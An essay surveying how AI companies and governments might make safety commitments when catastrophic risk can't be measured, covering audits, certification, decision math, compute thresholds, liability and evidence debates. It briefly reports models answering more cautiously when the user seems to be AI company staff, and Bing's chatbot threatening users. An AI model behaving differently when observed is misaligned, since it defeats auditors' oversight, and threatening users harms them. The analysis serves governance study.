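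But a company can't plan to stay below a threshold it doesn't know. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", which could help a company with one model, but it still wouldn't know how its next model would score. An auditor without a security clearance can't use the test. Independent researchers can't find out whether it gives the same result twice, or whether a high score predicts success against a well-defended network. The public can't tell whether the government treats companies equally. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, told O'Brien that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against a company it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic.

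The voluntary framework for developers was also still confidential in September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that people should not have to accept high-stakes AI on "institutional faith".

The government could keep an AI test's questions secret and publish much of the rest, as schools do with exams when they tell pupils the syllabus and the pass mark but not the questions. Officials could report which abilities the test covers, how much scores vary between runs, and how often a second laboratory with clearance reached the same result. That would make the test much more useful for compliance without revealing how to attack anything.

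### Graded audits and certificates for sale

Auditors who can't yet measure risk can still report how thoroughly they looked for it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". At level 1, an auditor has limited time and access, much like the outside testers some companies already invite. Level 4 would be thorough enough for governments to rely on in an international treaty, even if a company tried to deceive the auditors. The paper recommends level 1 as the minimum for developers of frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. It comes from AVERI, a non-profit organisation that promotes auditing but doesn't sell audits.

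These levels would grade the examination, not the product, as Common Criteria certificates do for software, but they would still help a reader decide how much to trust a favourable report.

Deeper access also has drawbacks. In September Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the right to publish and access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. Chiodo told Krywko that evaluators with a desk and a badge would befriend the staff and find it harder to criticise them. Amodei's plan would let Anthropic remove sensitive material from the reports, but not findings merely because they were unfavourable. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research shows how much a company can remove for security reasons alone.

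Models may also behave differently for an auditor. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company's employee. The effect was small on average, but it suggests that an auditor inside a company may see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

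Businesses can already be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It covers how an organisation manages AI, so a certificate mostly concerns procedure. Private firms sell the audits. Desai's firm, Schellman, certified Anthropic in 2025.

A newer certificate, AIUC-1, comes closer to certifying that safeguards passed a stated test, because it includes technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. Its owner, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), also sells insurance for AI agents. AIUC has joined with the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, to offer the certificate together with SOC 2, an established accountants' report on a company's security and related controls. Desai calls this promising, though her firm sells such services.

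Unlike most certifiers, AIUC has a financial interest in accurate tests because its insurance business may have to pay claims if the tests pass unsafe agents. It can also use those claims to see which tests predicted trouble. This works best for common losses, such as an agent that leaks customers' data. Past claims would tell an insurer very little about a catastrophe that has never happened.

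## Which safety commitments make sense when the hazard cannot be measured?

A company's promise to act "if the model is dangerous" looks empty if neither an auditor nor an insurer can tell how likely a catastrophe is. Nobody can tell when the condition holds, so nobody can show that the company has broken its promise. One could even call the promise incoherent, because the company commits to a definite action under a condition it admits it can't recognise.

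Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, treats a safety framework as a measurement model, a tool that social scientists use to estimate something they can't observe. For example, they may estimate the chance that a prisoner will reoffend from his criminal record and drug use. Similarly, an AI company estimates the risk of catastrophe from test scores and its plans for releasing the AI model, then expresses the result as a safety level.

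Kasirzadeh doubts that the levels in Anthropic's first policy were a valid measure of that risk. The policy counted only catastrophes that a single model directly caused, but criminals can combine several models that each seem safe, and AI might contribute to a disaster indirectly by worsening an arms race. It gave thousands of deaths as an example of a catastrophe but didn't justify that number. It also relied on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, but this depends on the testers' skill and can't cover every possible use. And the policy had no way to hold the company responsible if it put a dangerous model at too low a level. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but the objections about combined models and red-teaming apply to any framework that judges one model at a time by testing it.

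Kasirzadeh doesn't conclude that frameworks are pointless. Until better tests exist, she would consider putting the burden of proof on developers, widening their safety margins and having them release models in stages, with evidence of safety at each stage. Her proposal contains a good reply to the charge of incoherence, because a developer can promise what it will do when it can't tell how dangerous a model is. A ship's captain in fog can't keep a promise to turn away from every iceberg, because he can't see them all, but he can promise to slow down whenever he can't see a mile ahead, and his passengers can check whether he does.

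When the hazard cannot be measured, it makes sense for a company to commit to being cautious whenever a model's safety is in doubt. But this commitment can be weak, because it is hard to agree on whether an argument for a model's safety is good enough, and the company usually decides that for itself.

### When a test should not change the decision

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth of new models are dangerous. Releasing a dangerous one without safeguards causes a loss of 100. Safeguards cost 5 and prevent the loss completely, so they are worth having whenever the chance of danger exceeds 5 ÷ 100 = 5 percent.

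A company has a weak test with a sensitivity of 60 percent, meaning that it flags 60 percent of dangerous models. Its specificity is 80 percent, meaning that it clears 80 percent of harmless ones. Of 100 models, 20 are dangerous and the test clears 8 of them. It also clears 64 of the 80 harmless models. After a negative result, the chance of danger is therefore

8 ÷ (8 + 64) = 11 percent.

That is still above 5 percent, so the company should keep the safeguards on regardless of the test result. If the sensitivity were 95 percent, the test would miss only one dangerous model. The chance of danger after a negative result would then be 1 ÷ 65 = 1.5 percent, and the company could remove the safeguards.

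| Policy | Average cost per model, weak test | Average cost per model, good test |
|---|---|---|
| Never use safeguards | 20 | 20 |
| Use them only after a positive result | 9.4 | 2.75 |
| Always use them | 5 | 5 |

These costs include the losses from dangerous models that the test misses. With the weak test, a sensible company that promised safeguards "if the test is positive" ends up using them every time, so its conditional promise becomes unconditional. It then spends 5 per model on safeguards instead of the 1.4 it would have spent by following the test.

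The opposite happens when the precaution is expensive. Suppose a pause would cost 50 and prevent the same loss of 100, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of danger exceeds 50 percent. A positive result on the weak test raises the chance to only 43 percent, so the company would never pause, but a positive result on the good test raises it to 54 percent, which is enough to make the company pause.

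A weak test therefore gives a company reason to always take light precautions and never take burdensome ones. Anthropic's decisions fit this pattern, since it switched on manageable safeguards in 2025 and dropped its promise to pause in 2026. That doesn't prove that dropping the promise was right, because if the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, even the pause would be worthwhile at a 5 percent chance of danger.

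Nobody knows what share of models is dangerous, but the company may not need an exact figure. With the weak test and the cheap safeguards, the test result should affect the decision only if the share is between about 2 and 10 percent. The company should always use the safeguards if the share is higher, and they aren't worth having if it is lower.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a more formal method of this kind, Robust Decision Making, which climate planners use to look for options that do reasonably well in many possible futures instead of relying on one forecast. Its value for frontier AI is largely untested. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high or harms are hard to quantify. A calculation like the one above is therefore better for comparing promises than for setting a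 threshold.

### Acting on a test result

A company that promises to act on a test result needs a test good enough to change a sensible decision. In the example, where specificity is 80 percent, sensitivity has to exceed about 83 percent before a negative result justifies removing the safeguards. To measure a test's sensitivity, the company would need to try it on models already known to be dangerous, and there are no confirmed examples for the worst dangers.

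The result also has to be informative about risk. Ziosi and colleagues compare AI with American aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. AI companies instead mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. If a model can help with a weapon, harm is possible, but the risk also depends on who can use the model, how many of them want to do harm and what defences exist.

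A company can weaken this kind of promise by testing half-heartedly or by choosing a convenient comparison. Many developers now judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists. This is reasonable for one decision, because withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is freely available. But if every company compares its new model with its rivals' latest, total risk can grow a lot in small steps. Ten successive increases of 10 percent multiply the original risk by about 2.6, even though each company can truthfully report that it added little.

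An honest company can do harm too, if it treats a negative result on a weak test as permission to remove its safeguards.

### Acting unless safety is shown

Nuclear operators must show that their plants are safe enough, and the government decides what level of safety is enough. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, report that American operators must keep the estimated risk of reactor failure below one in 10,000 per reactor each year. The British regulator relies less on numbers. It judges each plant on its own safety case, a document in which the operator lists the hazards and argues that reducing the risk further would cost far more than it was worth.

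The British method suggests a company can make a case for safety without a single agreed measure of risk. A nuclear engineer can support that case with decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, but an AI developer has much less evidence. Under a voluntary framework, the developer also doesn't need a regulator to accept its argument. It can make its case easier to prove by narrowing the claim. For instance, it might show that a model gives little help to novices and leave out trained biologists.

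The main objection to this kind of promise is that nobody can prove a model completely safe, so strictly applying the promise could keep a harmless model off the market forever. This problem is serious when the alternative to proof is a pause, but much less so when it is a filter on dangerous requests. A company could therefore demand stronger proof of safety before removing safeguards such as filters than before releasing a model without a pause. In the example, it would remove the safeguards only when the chance of danger was below 5 percent, but would release a model without a pause at anything up to 50 percent.

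### Using training compute as a proxy

A developer can avoid some of the problems with tests by tying its safety commitment to training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The developer can estimate this number before training starts, and poor performance on tests can't conceal it.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act uses training compute in this way. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can also designate a model with equivalent abilities or impact, which helps when the count is misleading.

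A compute threshold will often be a poor guide to hazard, because compute has a clear unit but is only loosely linked to harm. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that once needed 10²⁵ calculations would need about a ninth as many after two years, or 1.1 × 10²⁴. A developer could then train an equally capable model while staying well below a threshold of 10²⁵. A developer can also deliberately stop training just short of the threshold, then improve the model with better tools and more time to reason.

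Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept that compute can be a poor proxy but defend its use for some purposes. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. A mistake in a compute threshold means some unnecessary paperwork if the threshold decides who must register a model with the government, but it can have far more serious consequences if the threshold decides who may release one. Even for release decisions, they argue, compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate the risks properly.

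Compute therefore seems better for deciding which models to examine than for deciding which are safe. The remaining danger is that people will assume a model is harmless because it was exempt from examination.

### Following a risk-management process

A company that can't measure its results can still adopt a management-based rule. Coglianese and Lazer recommended such rules when results are hard to measure and companies vary widely. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that AI meets both conditions. People use the same general-purpose model for research, programming and writing, and keep finding new uses, so no uniform test could cover them all. Coglianese and Crum would still expect a narrower product to pass an ordinary test, such as a braking test for a car's AI-assisted brakes.

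They would require AI companies to identify possible failures, test for them, monitor how people use the product and keep revising the plan. Their examples include a self-driving car that killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona in 2018. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more tests at night. That is plausible, though the need for such tests is easier to see after the crash.

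Whether a company will carry out its plan depends partly on who benefits. Coglianese and Lazer model the decision in two stages:

- If a firm expects to gain more from carrying out a plan than the planning costs, it will do both voluntarily.
- If planning looks too expensive but the finished plan turns out to save money, the firm only needs a push to plan. A factory may discover, for example, that it has been wasting costly chemicals.
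- If carrying out the plan costs the firm more than it gains, somebody has to enforce that stage too.

Preventing an AI catastrophe probably belongs in the last group, because most of the victims would be outsiders. A company's promise to assess its risks is therefore worth little unless the company also promises to act on what it finds.

The early record of U.S. food-safety plans shows how a process can fail. In 2000 and 2001 the Department of Agriculture examined 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations at 44, nearly always including an incomplete hazard analysis. The FDA inspected seafood plants about once a year, and on about half of those visits the product line it had chosen to inspect wasn't running. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a firm has little reason to list a hazard that an inspector is unlikely to notice and that would be expensive to fix.

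Even so, the food plans may have worked. After the meat rule took effect, the share of samples with salmonella fell by roughly 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product. This comparison doesn't separate the rule's effect from the effects of other changes in the same years.

The evidence on toxic chemicals is better. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied just over 31,000 American manufacturing plants, some of them in the 14 states that had adopted planning rules in the 1990s. Plants under these rules reduced their toxic releases more than other plants did and were more likely to prevent pollution at its source. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also consisted of management practices, but researchers found no such benefit. The legal backing of the state rules may explain the difference, though the programmes differed in other ways too.

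Coglianese and Nash reviewed several such studies in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* and concluded that these strategies can help but are unlikely to be reliable enough as society's main protection for the environment. AI also has no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory, which Bennear used to test the planning rules, so a company could follow a useless process for years before anyone found out.

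The most telling objection comes from Coglianese and Lazer themselves: where results are hard to measure, good management may be hard to recognise too.

### Promising to build the measure

A company can also promise to produce the missing measure by a set date, as members of the methane partnership do. It has to give someone the job and the money, and define success precisely enough that outsiders can tell whether it has succeeded.

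Vague goals are easy to meet in name only. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which set four milestones, including a classification of the ways AI could cause harm. Casper and colleagues reply that a large database of AI risks already existed, so it is unclear what more that milestone requires.

A company could make a firmer promise that by 30 June 2027 three outside laboratories will test the same ten models and agree on at least nine. It could add that the scores must predict how well novices perform in a laboratory trial, because three laboratories can agree on a test that measures the wrong thing. It should also state what happens if the work fails, since otherwise it can extend the deadline.

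The measure may be impossible to build in time, especially if developers replace the models before the trial ends. Research also protects nobody while it is under way. Both problems are smaller if the company keeps its safeguards on until the measure is ready.

That default also gives the company a reason to develop a better test. In the earlier example, a developer that must always use safeguards spends 5 per model. With the good test, it would spend only 1.75 on average, so it would gain from paying for one. A developer that has to act only on proof of danger has the opposite incentive, because it spends nothing as long as there is no test.

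### Pressure from outside

Outsiders can put pressure on a company without knowing how large the risk is. The simplest way is to require incident reports, because people can record that a safeguard failed without estimating how often it will fail in future. Coglianese and Crum point to an American aviation system that lets anyone anonymously report dangerous behaviour by pilots. A private group already collects reports of AI incidents, and Coglianese and Crum suggest moving towards a central, compulsory system.

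Incident reports provide much less evidence about disasters that haven't happened yet. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before it was destroyed in 1986. Nine successes alone are compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 28 percent per flight.

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens. Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary AI standards can carry legal weight, because American courts can judge negligence by what is reasonable, not just by what is common. In a 1932 case, a tugboat had no working radio receiver and cargo was lost. Most tugs had none either, but the court still found the owner at fault because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo. A court could similarly ask why an AI company had left out a cheap precaution that a published standard recommended.

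The threat of a lawsuit is weaker when the harm exceeds what the company could pay. Suppose the company in the example could pay only 20 of the 100. Safeguards would then be financially worthwhile for it only if the chance of danger exceeded 5 ÷ 20 = 25 percent. Since only 20 percent of models are dangerous, the company would leave the safeguards off unless a test raised its estimate of that chance above 25 percent.

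Since 1957 the United States has capped liability for nuclear accidents at the maximum insurance available to the industry. The cap helps victims get money quickly but does nothing to limit the damage. Kierans and colleagues would offer AI companies a similar cap in return for certified safety practices. That could produce better records, but a low cap would weaken a company's incentive to prevent accidents, just as having too little money to pay for the damage does.

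Liability can also discourage companies from measuring a hazard. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that if engineers describe possible design faults in emails, an opposing lawyer may later use those emails in court. A company that follows this advice has a reason to know less about its own product. Compulsory records would reduce the problem, since a missing risk assessment would then count against the company too.

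Insurers can apply pressure earlier by charging careless companies more. Even when past claims are no guide to the price, insurers can look at how a company is run. Research on the nuclear industry cited by Kierans and colleagues found that insurers, credit-rating agencies and courts increasingly judge operators on the quality of their governance, not just on whether they meet the legal minimum. An insurer that did this for AI would be rewarding good process, so it would find it as hard as a regulator does to tell real care from good paperwork.

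### Should governments wait for better evidence?

Some researchers and politicians think governments should be slow to impose strict AI rules while the evidence is thin. Bommasani and his co-authors argue that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the largest AI models, and called for an approach based on empirical evidence and science. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are meaningless because there are no past cases to check them against. They oppose basing policy on such estimates.

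There is a good case for this caution. A strict rule can stay in force after the knowledge behind it is out of date, as the Delaney clause did when chemists learned to detect ever smaller traces of carcinogens. A rule based on a poor test can push companies to improve their scores instead of their safety. If nobody can estimate a risk, a government can't tell whether a rule is worth the benefits it gives up.

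Casper and colleagues respond that waiting doesn't produce neutral evidence. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and many of them have received money from the technology industry. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of Bommasani's co-authors had business interests in AI that the article did not disclose. Readers should know about such interests, but having them doesn't make the article's argument wrong.

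Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is also a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 aims, such as model registration, external risk assessments, whistleblower protections and incident reports. To those who fear that such rules will lead to stricter ones, they reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers.

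The two sides agree on more than they appear to. Bommasani and his co-authors also call for a registry, testing and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues complain that Bommasani's group gives regulators no particular role in these. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which consists mostly of process rules. The remaining dispute is mainly over how much governments should compel and how soon.

Experience with nanomaterials supports Casper and colleagues on compulsory reporting, since France's compulsory scheme drew far more reports than Britain's voluntary one. But they probably underestimate the work that process rules create when they call the burden of registration practically negligible. A large AI developer can easily handle the paperwork, but government staff also have to read it. In 2002, officials in two large American meat-inspection offices said they might need up to five more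 years just to review the safety plans they already had.
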